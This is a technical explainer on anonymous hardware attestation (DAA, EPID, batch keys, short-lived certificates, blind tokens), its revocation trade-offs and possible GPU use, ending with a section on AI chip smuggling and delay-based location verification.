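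1. The chip picks a random secret *f* and a random mask *a*. It sends the issuer *U* = *R*ᶠ × *S*ᵃ modulo *n*. The mask prevents the issuer from working out *f*.
2. The chip proves in zero knowledge that it knows the *f* and *a* inside *U*. It also sends a pseudonym calculated from *f*, which lets the issuer reject leaked secrets and notice a chip that keeps joining with new ones.
3. The issuer encrypts a random number with the chip's endorsement key. The chip decrypts it and returns a hash of that number and *U*, which shows that *U* came from a genuine chip.
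4. The issuer picks a random prime *e* and a random number *b*. It calculates *A*, the *e*-th root of *Z* / (*U* × *S*ᵇ) modulo *n*, and sends *A*, *e* and *b* to the chip.
5. The chip adds the two masks to get *v* = *a* + *b*.

The chip now has a certificate (*A*, *e*, *v*) that satisfies *A*ᵉ × *R*ᶠ × *S*ᵛ = *Z* modulo *n*. The issuer has signed *f* without seeing it. But the issuer knows which chip received *A*, so the chip must never show *A* to a verifier.

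To sign a message, the chip disguises *A* and proves that the disguised certificate is valid:

1. The chip takes a number *B*, called the base, and calculates the pseudonym *K* = *B*ᶠ. The base is either random or a hash of a name that the verifier supplies.
2. It picks a random *w* and calculates *A′* = *A* × *S*⁻ʷ and *v′* = *v* + *e* × *w*. The extra factors cancel, so *A′*, *e* and *v′* still form a valid certificate on *f*.
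3. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows the *e*, *f* and *v′* that fit *A′*, and that the same *f* produced *K*. The challenge is a hash that includes the verifier's nonce and the message.
4. It sends *B*, *K*, *A′* and the proof.

The verifier checks the proof against the issuer's public numbers, which are the same for every chip in the group. Since *w* is new each time, *A′* looks like an unrelated random number in every signature, even to the issuer.

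The message can be the firmware measurements or a newly generated attestation key, which then signs the measurements in the ordinary way. The second option needs only one anonymous signature for many reports, but anyone who sees two reports signed by the same attestation key can link them.

A TPM is slow, so the rest of the computer, called the host, does much of the computation. The TPM does only the steps that need *f*, and the host disguises the certificate. A compromised host therefore cannot sign without the TPM, but it can destroy anonymity by attaching a serial number to every message. Camenisch notes that the host could do this under any scheme, because it carries all the TPM's communication. If the owner removes the malicious software, later signatures are anonymous again.

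### What DAA guarantees

Camenisch lists three security requirements. A chip can sign only if it has joined the group, which requires a certified endorsement key. A verifier cannot link a signature to the chip's joining, or to another signature made with a different base. If someone extracts a chip's secret and verifiers learn of it, the verifiers can recognise every signature made with that secret.

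These guarantees rest on mathematical assumptions that researchers believe but have not proved. The first guarantee needs the strong RSA assumption, which is that nobody given *n* and a random number *u* can feasibly find any exponent above 1 and a matching root of *u* modulo *n*. Anonymity needs the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. It implies that an observer who has two bases and a chip's pseudonym for the first cannot feasibly tell the chip's pseudonym for the second from a random member of the group. The proofs also treat the hash function as if it gave a random output for every new input.

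Researchers later found mistakes in DAA schemes. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen used an automated tool to find a privacy vulnerability in the original scheme that an attacker could exploit just by watching. They also published a corrected version. In *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (2016), Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann found errors in the security proofs of several newer schemes. An error in a proof may not allow an attack, but by then millions of chips contained DAA, and hardware is hard to fix.

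### One pseudonym for each scope

If the chip uses a new random base for each signature, nobody can link its signatures. But a verifier sometimes needs limited linking. For example, if a cloud provider claims to have assigned a customer eight GPUs and the customer receives eight anonymous signatures, one GPU could have produced all eight.

The customer can prevent one GPU from being counted as several by setting a scope, such as "Customer A, March". Each GPU hashes this name to get the base *B*, and sends a scoped pseudonym, *K* = *B*ᶠ, with its signature. Each GPU has its own value of *K* for that scope and repeats it if it signs twice, so eight different values mean eight different GPUs.

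For example, suppose two chips have the secrets 3 and 7, and the arithmetic is modulo 23. The name of one scope gives the base 2, and the name of another gives the base 3.

| Scope | Chip with *f* = 3 | Chip with *f* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 2 | 2³ = 8 | 2⁷ = 128, which becomes 13 |
| *B* = 3 | 3³ = 27, which becomes 4 | 3⁷ = 2,187, which becomes 2 |

A verifier in the first scope that receives 8, 13 and 8 knows that one chip signed twice. A verifier in the second scope receives 4 and 2. If the two verifiers share these values, they still have to work out whether 4 came from the same chip as 8 or the same chip as 13.

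With numbers this small, the verifiers can match the pseudonyms in seconds. They try each of the 11 possible exponents until they find that 2³ = 8, then calculate 3³ = 4, which matches the other pseudonym. A secure scheme needs a far larger group. A modern one might have about 2²⁵⁶ members, and the best general methods known for ordinary computers would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover *f*. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, the verifiers also cannot feasibly match the pseudonyms without recovering *f*.

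The bases have to come from a suitable hash so that nobody knows how they are related. Modulo 23, for example, 3 equals 2⁸. Anyone who knows this can convert pseudonyms from one scope to the other by raising them to the 8th power, which turns 8 into 4 and 13 into 2, without learning either secret. A verifier that could choose its bases freely could arrange such a relationship. In DAA, the host calculates the base from the name, and the verifier can repeat the calculation.

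The scope determines how much a verifier can link. In their slide deck *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, Brickell and Li suggest that a bank could use one permanent name, while a film-streaming service could change its name daily. They advise against random bases when people register accounts, because a thief with one extracted key could then open any number of accounts unnoticed, whereas a named base would give all those accounts the same pseudonym.

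Two verifiers that use the same name can link a chip's signatures, so someone on the chip's side has to check the names. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme from Pairings*, therefore define the goal as "user controlled" anonymity. For a rented GPU, the cloud provider may control the software that checks the names. A tenant might want to keep using one name for a long time to see whether it keeps getting the same chips, and the provider might refuse.

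Camenisch describes a way for a verifier to watch for copied keys without linking everything a chip does. The chip first signs with a long-lasting base, which gives it a pseudonym, and the verifier checks that this pseudonym has not appeared too often. If it has not, the verifier issues a single-use anonymous credential. The chip then uses the credential with a random base to get the service. The verifier can count how often each chip asks for credentials, but cannot tell which chip used which credential.

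### Group signatures and the opening authority

DAA developed from group signatures, which also let a member sign for a group without showing which member signed. The main difference is that most group signature schemes have an opening authority, which can identify the signer of any signature. That authority could be the vendor, a court or a regulator.

A scheme can support opening by having the signer encrypt its identity with the authority's public key and attach the result. The signer also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted identity is the one in its own certificate, since it could otherwise encrypt another chip's identity. Ordinary verifiers can check the proof but cannot decrypt the identity. Camenisch notes that the credentials behind DAA can support this.

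DAA has no opening authority, so neither the issuer nor anyone else can identify the signer of an ordinary signature. This protects owners from a dishonest authority and from a thief who steals the authority's key. But if a chip is misused, nobody can trace it from its signature alone.

Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, considered making revocation easier by adding opening, which lets an authority trace any signature to the device that made it. They rejected it because the authority could do this at any time without the user noticing. They preferred a system in which a user can check the revocation lists and, if the device is not on them, be sure that nobody is tracing it.

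### How EPID revokes a chip it cannot identify

DAA verifiers can reject a stolen secret once they know it, but a careful thief would not publish it. Brickell and Li (2007) point out in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that DAA could deal with a merely suspected chip only if users gave up some unlinkability. They designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to revoke such a chip while keeping the others anonymous. Intel later used EPID for SGX and has since retired the scheme.

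In one example, a server sends out keys for protected films. A thief extracts one device's EPID key, uses it to get a film key, and puts the film key into a copying program. Investigators who find the program can extract the film key and look up the signature used to request it. They then know that the signer has a stolen EPID key, but not which key it is or which device it came from.

EPID therefore has two revocation lists. One contains leaked secrets *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. For each *f*ᵢ on this list, the verifier takes the base and pseudonym from the new signature and checks that:

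*K* ≠ *B*^(*f*ᵢ)

If the two sides are equal, the signature came from a leaked secret. This check requires no extra work from the chip and doesn't lengthen the signature. But once *f*ᵢ is published, anyone can run the same check on old signatures and identify the ones that chip made. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for revoked devices, but it also affects an innocent owner whose chip an attacker has broken into.

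The other list contains the base and pseudonym (*B*ᵢ, *K*ᵢ) from each suspicious signature. The verifier sends this list to the chip, and for each entry the chip proves in zero knowledge that:

*K* = *B*ᶠ and *K*ᵢ ≠ *B*ᵢᶠ

In other words, the secret used for the new signature was not used for the old one. The chip cannot reveal *B*ᵢᶠ for comparison, because the number would be the same every time the chip was checked against the same entry, and verifiers could use it to link the chip's signatures.

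Brickell and Li use an existing proof by Jan Camenisch and Victor Shoup that avoids this problem. The chip divides *B*ᵢᶠ by *K*ᵢ and raises the result to a new random power. In the example modulo 23, suppose the list contains the pair (2, 13), which came from the chip with *f* = 7. The chip with *f* = 3 divides 8 by 13, which gives 13 in this arithmetic. It sends 4 if its random power is 5, and 18 if the power is 4 the next time. The chip with *f* = 7 divides 13 by 13 and gets 1, and every power of 1 is 1. The verifier rejects a 1 and learns nothing useful from any other number. The chip must also prove that it did the calculation correctly.

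### What a long revocation list costs

Brickell and Li's 2010 version of EPID uses elliptic curves, which allow much shorter numbers than the 2007 original. At a 128-bit security level, a signature takes 257 bytes when the list of suspicious signatures is empty, compared with 2,800 bytes in the original. Each entry on the list adds a separate proof to the signature.

Exponentiation, or raising a number to a power, takes most of the computing time. Signing requires four exponentiations, and each suspicious signature adds three for the chip and two for the verifier. In their slides, Brickell and Li put signing at under 20 milliseconds, plus under 10 milliseconds for each suspicious signature. The table multiplies these limits to show how the time grows. The sizes are estimates based on a standard form of the proof, which has one group element and three 256-bit numbers, or about 129 bytes.

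| Suspicious signatures on the list | Exponentiations by the chip | Upper limit on signing time | Estimated signature size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 0.12 seconds | 1.5 KB |
| 1,000 | 3,004 | 10 seconds | 129 KB |
| 100,000 | 300,004 | 17 minutes | 12.9 MB |

Faster processors would reduce the times, but both time and size would still grow in proportion to the length of the list. Brickell and Li say the chip can do almost all the work before it knows the message. Another technique processes the entries together, reducing the chip's work from three exponentiations per entry to two. Even so, a GPU that attests every hour could not reasonably spend 15 minutes each time proving that it is not on a list.

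Leaked secrets take less computation to check. They add nothing to the signature, and the verifier does one exponentiation for each. By the same arithmetic, checking 100,000 of them would take less than six minutes on one processor, and a data centre could divide the work among many processors.

Brickell and Li expected revocation lists to stay short because a vendor would revoke a key only after somebody had extracted it from the hardware, which normally takes a physical attack. The vendor would not revoke the key of a stolen or resold computer, since the chip inside is still genuine. But if a cheap physical attack such as TEE.fail let people extract keys from thousands of machines, the lists could grow quickly.

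If a list gets too long, the slides propose moving everyone to a new group. Each chip proves to the issuer that it is not on the old lists and receives a new certificate. Verifiers then stop accepting the old group. Every honest chip has to contact the issuer again, which is inconvenient for isolated data centres.

*PEREA* presents a different trade-off. In its scheme, the server's work depends on a fixed window rather than on the length of the list. The window is the number of later logins within which the server must catch a misbehaving user, so a thief who stays unnoticed for longer escapes revocation.

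### How a revocation list can be misused

A dishonest list manager could use EPID's second list to link signatures. The manager could add an anonymous signature from March to the list and watch which machine can no longer sign in April, since that machine made the March signature. This method needs no opening authority, but it works only if the machine is blocked from signing.

With EPID, owners can detect this kind of tracing, because the chip receives the revocation list and can alert its owner if it is listed. In the slides, a revocation authority signs each list and the chip checks the signature, so an ordinary verifier cannot make up a list to test a suspicion. The owner still has to trust the authority to add only signatures from compromised chips.

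Most EPID designs assume that the list manager is honest, according to *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2026). An entry contains only part of a signature, so a chip cannot check whether the signature was valid, and a malicious manager could insert specially constructed numbers. Jeudy and Sanders designed their scheme to stay secure even in that case, so each verifier can keep its own list without a central authority.

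### Protection against quantum computers

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that the elliptic-curve version of EPID is insecure against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could calculate *f* from *B* and *K*. An observer could store the signatures that chips make today and link them once such a computer exists. An owner who wants a chip's history to stay private for 20 years therefore needs a quantum-resistant scheme well before those 20 years are over.

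The replacements have much larger signatures. Jeudy and Sanders report that an early scheme based on lattice problems, which quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently, had signatures of about 850 MB and took hundreds of seconds to sign and verify. Chen and colleagues' scheme, which is built from hash functions, takes nearly 90 seconds to produce a signature of about 11.8 MB when 1,000 signatures have been revoked.

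Jeudy and Sanders reduce the size further. In the older lattice scheme, the chip has to prove in zero knowledge that it prepared several numbers correctly for every entry on the list. In theirs, the zero-knowledge proof stays the same length however long the list is, and the chip adds one short number per entry. They calculate a size of about 170 KB with 10 entries and 5.3 MB with 1,000. At the same rate, 100,000 entries would take roughly 520 MB. They have not implemented the scheme yet, so there are no measured times.

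Designs without EPID's second list are simpler. *Hash-based Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a quantum-resistant DAA scheme for groups of up to 2⁶⁰ members, far more than the number of chips any vendor makes. Researchers are also developing group signatures based on lattices. *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited* (Delhom, Fouque and colleagues, 2026) deals with static groups, whose membership is fixed from the start. A chip vendor would need to add members as it makes new chips.

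### Where DAA stands in current standards

The IETF has been working on adding DAA to its attestation architecture. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2025) adds a role called the DAA issuer. When a chip joins a group, the issuer acts as verifier and relying party, because it checks the chip's evidence and decides whether to give the chip a credential. When the chip later signs, the issuer acts as endorser for the whole group, and one group certificate replaces the separate certificates for individual chips. The issuer can be the chip's manufacturer or an independent company.

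The draft requires the group to be large enough for anonymity but sets no minimum size. It also requires that the evidence not identify the chip, so a report signed with DAA could not include a serial number.

Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) revised the draft in March, and it reached the working group's last call, the final round of comments before the group sends a document on for approval. It expired in September, but IETF drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them, so the expiry does not mean the group rejected it. The 2025 version lists one implementation, an open-source library for TPM 2.0 chips from the company Ubitech, which rates it as ready for production.

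In a separate draft from May 2026, *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, Ounsworth and Tschofenig recommend that a verifier give the relying party a simple answer such as "baseline satisfied" instead of a list of component versions. If the relying party needs an identifier, they prefer one that is specific to that party or expires soon. A verifier can do this without DAA by replacing the chip's real identifier with a different pseudonym for each relying party, but it could then link everything, as a privacy CA can.

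### What DAA would take on a GPU

In 2010, Brickell and Li gave a graphics chip as an example of a device that could use EPID. An Nvidia GPU already has a fused device identity key, which could serve the same purpose as a TPM's endorsement key. Nvidia could act as issuer and let each GPU join the EPID group once, in the factory or when the customer installs it.

Nvidia's current reports use an ordinary signature, so DAA would have to work alongside it. One option is for the GPU to generate a new attestation key for each scope and sign that key with DAA. The new key could then sign the measurements with the existing kind of signature. The GPU's present attestation key would not be suitable, because it changes only with a firmware update.

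The verifier would check a group certificate instead of a device certificate. Nvidia could no longer learn from an online query about the group's status which GPU somebody was checking. Nvidia would also have to drop the ueid from its tokens or replace it with a scoped pseudonym. It would still see the network addresses of customers who used its services, and tenants could still recognise a GPU by its timing.

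For confidential virtual machines, AMD's shared VLEK is a much simpler way than DAA to hide individual CPUs from a cloud provider's customers, but if the key is stolen, verifiers can't reject it without rejecting every CPU that shares it. DAA would give each CPU its own secret, so verifiers could reject a stolen one and keep accepting the rest.

Hiding a chip's identity makes attestation more complex. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* describes the TPM's privacy-preserving protocols as difficult to deploy in large networks. A GPU vendor would have to add new cryptography to firmware that protects its customers' most valuable secrets, and an error there could do more harm than the tracking the cryptography was meant to prevent.

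## Why did Intel drop anonymous attestation, and what lighter designs exist?

Intel replaced EPID mainly because data-centre customers wanted to check machines without relying on Intel's servers. Intel could have met most of their demands and kept the anonymity. But anonymity weakens security, because a thief who extracts one key can pose as thousands of machines without verifiers noticing. Simpler designs give chips some anonymity by sharing keys between them, replacing keys often or issuing single-use tokens. Chip makers have built DAA and EPID into billions of devices, but browsers never supported the version meant for website logins, and Intel has closed its EPID service.

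### Intel's reasons

Intel designed the first versions of SGX for personal computers. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues explained in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) that a company sending secrets to somebody's PC wanted proof that the PC had SGX, while the owner did not want anyone to track the PC from one attestation to the next. EPID provided that proof without making the PC trackable.

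Intel gives four reasons for offering DCAP to data centres. Customers are reluctant to outsource trust decisions, and a single point of verification has drawbacks. Some networks cannot reach internet services while they are running, so their servers cannot wait for an answer from Intel. Some customers also have requirements that conflict with EPID's anonymity.

Disagreement over grace periods shows why customers wanted to make their own decisions. A grace period is the time operators get to install a security fix before Intel's service reports their machines as out of date. Intel says some software vendors wanted a long one, some a short one and some none, while others wanted it to vary with the service they provided. Intel's single service could not reasonably apply a different policy for each vendor, so it used a default that satisfied most of them, whereas a vendor that runs its own verifier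 can set its own grace period.

Intel's guide does not specify which requirements conflict with anonymity, but a likely example is a company's need to identify its own servers. The company has no reason to keep them anonymous to itself, and may want to confirm that a machine is on its inventory. *Blindfold* (2022) similarly explains that DCAP gives up the machine's privacy because customers mainly use it within one organisation.

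Only this last reason counts against anonymous signatures. The other three are objections to depending on Intel's servers, and Intel could have removed that dependence by publishing the groups' public keys and letting customers verify EPID signatures themselves. Chen and colleagues showed with OPERA that this can work. But DCAP was simpler because it uses ordinary signatures and doesn't require a chip to prove that it isn't on a list.

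Intel said it left EPID out of its newer Xeon Scalable CPUs mainly because data-centre customers had already moved to DCAP, which gave them more control.

### What each system hid, and from whom

EPID hid the chip's identity from relying parties but sent every verification through Intel. Intel put all machines with the same CPU type and security version into one group, and each group contained millions of machines, according to Chen and colleagues. The relying party learned only which group the machine was in, and even Intel could not tell from a quote which machine had signed it.

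Intel learned a lot about the software, though. SGX encrypted each quote so that only Intel's service could decrypt it. From each check, Intel learned which developer had requested it, which program was running, who had signed the program, and the 64 bytes of data the program had attached. Intel could usually see the developer's network address too.

Under EPID, Intel could see which programs an operator's customers were running, but not on which servers. With DCAP and a cache, Intel sees none of the quotes, but every relying party can identify the server. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker in a public cloud could use this information to get onto the same machine as a victim.

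Another proposal uses DCAP and EPID together. A server would show its DCAP certificate to an issuing enclave, which would check it and give the server an EPID key without recording the certificate. The server would then sign with the EPID key. Relying parties could verify the signatures themselves but could not recognise the server, and Intel would not see the signatures.

### What a thief can do with one anonymous key

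Researchers have extracted attestation keys from genuine Intel CPUs, and *CacheOut* (2020) warns that one compromised EPID key breaches the security of the whole SGX ecosystem. A single key is this dangerous because EPID signatures are anonymous. A thief could use one key to sign for 10,000 nonexistent servers, with a new random base each time. Every signature would be valid, and a verifier could not tell whether they came from 10,000 machines or one.

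If each machine has its own certificate, all 10,000 reports signed with a copied key contain the same certificate. A verifier that receives that certificate from 300 networks in a day can conclude that somebody has copied the key, and the vendor can revoke the certificate without affecting any other machine.

Counting certificates exposes a copied key only if somebody sees enough of the reports. Nvidia's online service receives certificates from many customers, so it could notice one. Intel doesn't receive the quotes under DCAP, so it is less able to notice. A thief who posed as one server to each of 100 companies would look normal to all of them unless they compared records. Verifying through one central service makes copied keys easier to catch, but it also makes it easier to track legitimate chips. Counting certificates would not help against a thief who wants one company's model weights,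 because that thief needs only one fake server.

Anonymous attestation can also expose copied keys if it uses scoped pseudonyms. If an AI company sets the scope "Company A, March", all 10,000 fake servers have the same pseudonym, so the company can see that they share one key. Within one company, this works as well as a device certificate. But if 100 companies used separate scopes, the thief would have a different pseudonym at each, and nobody could match them. A shared scope such as "all customers, today" would catch the thief, but it would also let the companies link honest chips for that day.

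### Keys that many chips share

A manufacturer can avoid the cryptography of DAA by giving every device in a production batch the same ordinary key. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in without passwords, calls this Basic Attestation. FIDO devices, such as security keys, use it to prove their model to a website. The alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) acknowledges that, as usual with shared keys, extracting the key from one device compromises the whole batch.

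Google adopted batch keys for Android phones. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) reports that manufacturers had to install a Google-supplied batch key on devices with Android 8.0 or later. The Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* requires that enough devices share each key to prevent it from identifying any one of them. Manufacturers can meet this requirement, for example, by switching to a new key only after making 100,000 units of a model. A popular phone then has an anonymity set of about 100,000, but a model with only 20,000 units has a set of at most 20,000.

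When a batch of chips shares a key, a larger batch gives each chip more anonymity, but revoking the key disqualifies every chip in the batch. Suppose attackers extract keys from five of a million chips, each in a different batch. With batches of 100,000, revocation disqualifies 500,000 chips, of which 499,995 are uncompromised. With batches of 1,000, it disqualifies only 5,000, but each chip is anonymous within a much smaller group.

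Google publishes one list of all revoked and suspended keys. *Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide from A-SIT Plus, which makes software for checking Android attestations, says Google estimates how many devices a revocation would affect. Google often acts quickly once somebody starts reusing a leaked key at scale.

Revoking one leaked key could disqualify a whole batch of rented GPUs until they got new keys. A batch of 100,000 GPUs would fill 12,500 eight-GPU servers.

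AMD's VLEK is also a shared key, but it is shared only among one cloud provider's CPUs of the same product and firmware version. AMD's documents give no group sizes. If a provider had 50,000 Milan CPUs and had updated the firmware on 30,000 of them, those 30,000 would share one key and the other 20,000 would share another.

Revoking a stolen VLEK may be awkward because, according to AMD, all VLEK certificates have serial number zero, like VCEK certificates. New firmware would give the provider a new key, and relying parties could then refuse the old version, but the provider would first have to update every CPU in the group.

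### Keys that expire after two months

Google has since moved Android to short-lived keys. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes how the system, called Remote Key Provisioning, works:

1. In the factory, each device generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer sends the public key to Google, and the private key never leaves the device.
2. When the owner connects the device to the internet, it generates new attestation keys and asks Google to certify them. It signs the request with its permanent key.
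3. One Google server checks that the request came from a known device, but cannot see the new attestation keys. Google then certifies those keys.
4. The device stores the certificates and uses a different attestation key for each app.

The certificates last for up to two months. The device requests more when they expire or when it runs out.

Google in effect acts as a privacy CA, the intermediary that DAA's inventors wanted to remove. The FIDO Alliance had objected that a device would need to contact a privacy CA for every new login key, and that the CA would learn which websites each user visits. Android devices avoid both problems by fetching keys in advance and assigning them to apps later.

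Bires says that Google cannot link an attestation key to the device that requested it, because the server that identifies the device has no access to the key. But Google runs all the servers, so users have to trust Google to keep them separate. Bires does not give the size of the anonymity set. An app can recognise a device for as long as the device uses the same key with that app, which is at most about two months. The key therefore works much like a pseudonym scoped to one app and one period.

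Revocation affects only the compromised device. Google refuses to certify new keys for it, and the old certificates soon expire. If the cause was a software flaw, Google can resume certifying keys once the owner has installed a fix. Google introduced the system as an option in Android 12 and planned to require it from Android 13, although A-SIT Plus says it is required from Android 15.

Nvidia could use its GPUs' device identity keys in the same way. If each certificate lasted two months, Nvidia would receive about six requests a year for each GPU, instead of one every time somebody checks the GPU's certificate. An isolated data centre would have to arrange a connection for each renewal.

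### Single-use tokens

A vendor can also use a blind signature to sign a token without seeing it. The chip masks the token, the vendor signs the masked version, and the chip removes the mask from the signature. The internet company Cloudflare uses a token system of this general kind called Privacy Pass, and Meta runs its own Anonymous Credential Service, according to *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025).

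One version of Privacy Pass uses RSA signatures. As a small example, suppose the vendor's public key is the number 33 and the exponent 3, and its secret exponent is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 33.

1. The chip picks the token 5 and the mask 2. It sends the vendor 5 × 2³ = 40, which becomes 7.
2. The vendor checks the chip's device certificate and signs by calculating 7⁷, which becomes 28.
3. The chip divides 28 by its mask and gets 14, which is the vendor's signature on 5.
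4. A verifier checks that 14³ = 2,744 becomes 5.

The vendor has seen 7 and 28, but not 5 or 14. Other tokens with other masks would also have produced 7, so the vendor cannot tell later which chip received the token. A real system uses far larger numbers. It also signs a hash of the token, because otherwise anyone could pick a signature first and calculate a token to match.

Tokens limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. If the vendor gives each chip 24 tokens a day, enough for hourly attestation, a thief with one device key can make at most 24 false attestations a day. Verifiers must share a list of used tokens, or the thief could use each token once with every verifier. To revoke the chip, the vendor stops issuing tokens to it. Any unused tokens stay valid until the vendor changes its signing key, which also cancels the unused tokens of honest chips.

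The anonymity set is all the chips that received tokens under the same signing key. A dishonest vendor could recognise each chip's tokens by signing them with a different key, so chips would have to check that they all have the same public key. If a chip redeemed each token immediately after receiving it, the vendor might also guess from the timing which chip it was.

A token shows that the vendor recognised a genuine chip but does not cover the firmware measurements. A GPU could solve this by generating a new attestation key, putting the key's hash in the token before masking the token, and signing its measurements with that key. Because the vendor could not see the masked hash, it would have to trust the GPU's firmware to include only keys that the GPU had generated and kept secret.

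### The designs compared

The last row of the table covers ordinary device certificates checked through a cache. The cache keeps the vendor from seeing the checks, but relying parties can still identify the chip.

| Design | Anonymity set | Who can still link a chip's attestations | Effect of revoking one compromised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPID | Millions of machines in Intel's groups | Verifiers that use the same named base | Other chips do extra work if the stolen key is unknown |
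| Batch key | About 100,000 for a popular Android phone | Nobody, from the key alone | The whole batch fails |
| AMD VLEK | One provider's CPUs of one product and firmware version (size not published) | The cloud provider, which knows where each virtual machine runs | The whole group fails until it gets a new key |
| Short-lived certificates | Not published | One app for up to two months, or Google if it combined its servers' records | Only that device fails, within two months |
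| Blind-signed tokens | All chips with tokens under the same signing key (size not published) | Nobody, from the token alone | That chip gets no more tokens |
| Device certificate with a cache | One chip | Everyone who receives the evidence | Only that chip fails, after the next refresh |

### How widely companies adopted anonymous attestation

*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* describes DAA in TPMs and EPID in SGX as the largest deployments related to anonymous credentials, on billions of devices. That figure includes devices that have the feature but don't use it, and it dates from January 2025, three months before Intel closed its EPID service.

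It is unclear how many TPMs support DAA. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* says that every TPM implements it, but *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) describes it as optional in version 2.0. The DAA in the older version 1.2 is no longer secure, according to *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019). When Intel was designing SGX, it also noticed a lack of services that let people use the TPM for general attestation.

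The FIDO Alliance wrote its own version, ECDAA, to avoid the problems of batch keys. Each group contains only one device model, so a signature proves the model, and the anonymity set is all the units that have joined the group. ECDAA has no named bases, because FIDO devices use a different login key for each website and the attestation must be just as hard to link. A website therefore cannot detect that one stolen ECDAA key is being used for many accounts. It can only check signatures against a list of keys known to have leaked.

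Hardware also limited the design of ECDAA, which the FIDO Alliance wanted to work with TPM 2.0. Cryptographers found that the TPM's 256-bit curve gives only about 96 bits of security, and the specification now advises against using that curve.

ECDAA needed support from WebAuthn, the standard that lets websites use FIDO devices through a browser. In June 2019, Jones (2019) reported that the WebAuthn working group had decided not to register identifiers for ECDAA because its security was uncertain. The following April, de Water (2020), in *Remove ECDAA?*, found no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, and FIDO's database of devices contained none that used it. Jones (2020) replied that without an identifier, ECDAA was already unusable.

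On 27 May 2020, Langley (2020), in *Remove mentions of ECDAA*, deleted ECDAA, an anonymous attestation scheme, from the draft WebAuthn standard. Angelogianni, Politis and Xenakis (2021), in *How many FIDO protocols are needed?*, attribute the removal to a lack of browser support. The same edition of WebAuthn added an option for companies to identify individual devices. The FIDO Alliance still published a new version of the ECDAA specification in May 2022.

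Anonymous credentials have done better where one organisation controls most of the system. The messaging service Signal uses them for private groups, and Cloudflare and Meta can change both the servers that issue their tokens and the servers that accept them. Intel had similar control over EPID because it made the chips and ran the only verifier. ECDAA needed device makers, browser developers and websites to adopt it together. Nvidia controls its GPUs' firmware and supplies the main verification software, so it would have to persuade fewer companies to adopt anonymous credentials.

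## Why do governments want to identify specific chips, and what do they require?

The US government wants to find AI chips that smugglers have moved to China and other places its export controls cover. The Chip Security Act, which was close to passing Congress in early December 2026, would require exported AI chips to come with some way of detecting such smuggling. One way is to time a chip's signed reply to a server, which shows roughly the farthest the chip can be from that server. Without waiting for the law, Nvidia plans to make some foreign cloud companies use its monitoring software. Tracing a smuggled chip to its buyer requires identifying the specific chip, but counting chips or showing that they are in a permitted country may not.

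### How many chips smugglers divert

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls and grants licences. BIS can approve a buyer and a destination, but the chips can move afterwards. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a common route, in which a shell company in an unrestricted country buys the chips and smugglers take them to China or elsewhere. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

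Estimates of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS think-tank paper that draws on reports by six news outlets. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Another arranged a $103 million order, and Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

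The first order works out to $50,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the server. At that price, the three cases together would involve about 12,000 GPUs. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands is therefore right only if there were many more deals than these, and the true number could be well below or above it.

AI chips also reach countries other than China. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 of them, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months.

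Chinese developers have a strong motive to buy American chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, CNAS found only two trained on Chinese chips. This shows demand but does not prove smuggling, because the developers could have bought American chips legally or rented them abroad.

Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls the diversion "indisputable" in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, but says the exact volume is still unknown.

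### How a delay limits a chip's distance

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* between the chip and the landmark has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. In optical fibre, *v* is about 200,000 km/s, so a reply after 20 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.02 / 2 = 2,000 km away. The table applies the formula to a landmark in Singapore.

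| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | What a landmark in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | The chip is in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 5 ms | 500 km | The chip is not in China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | The chip is not in Shenzhen or nearly anywhere else in China |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | The chip could be in Beijing |

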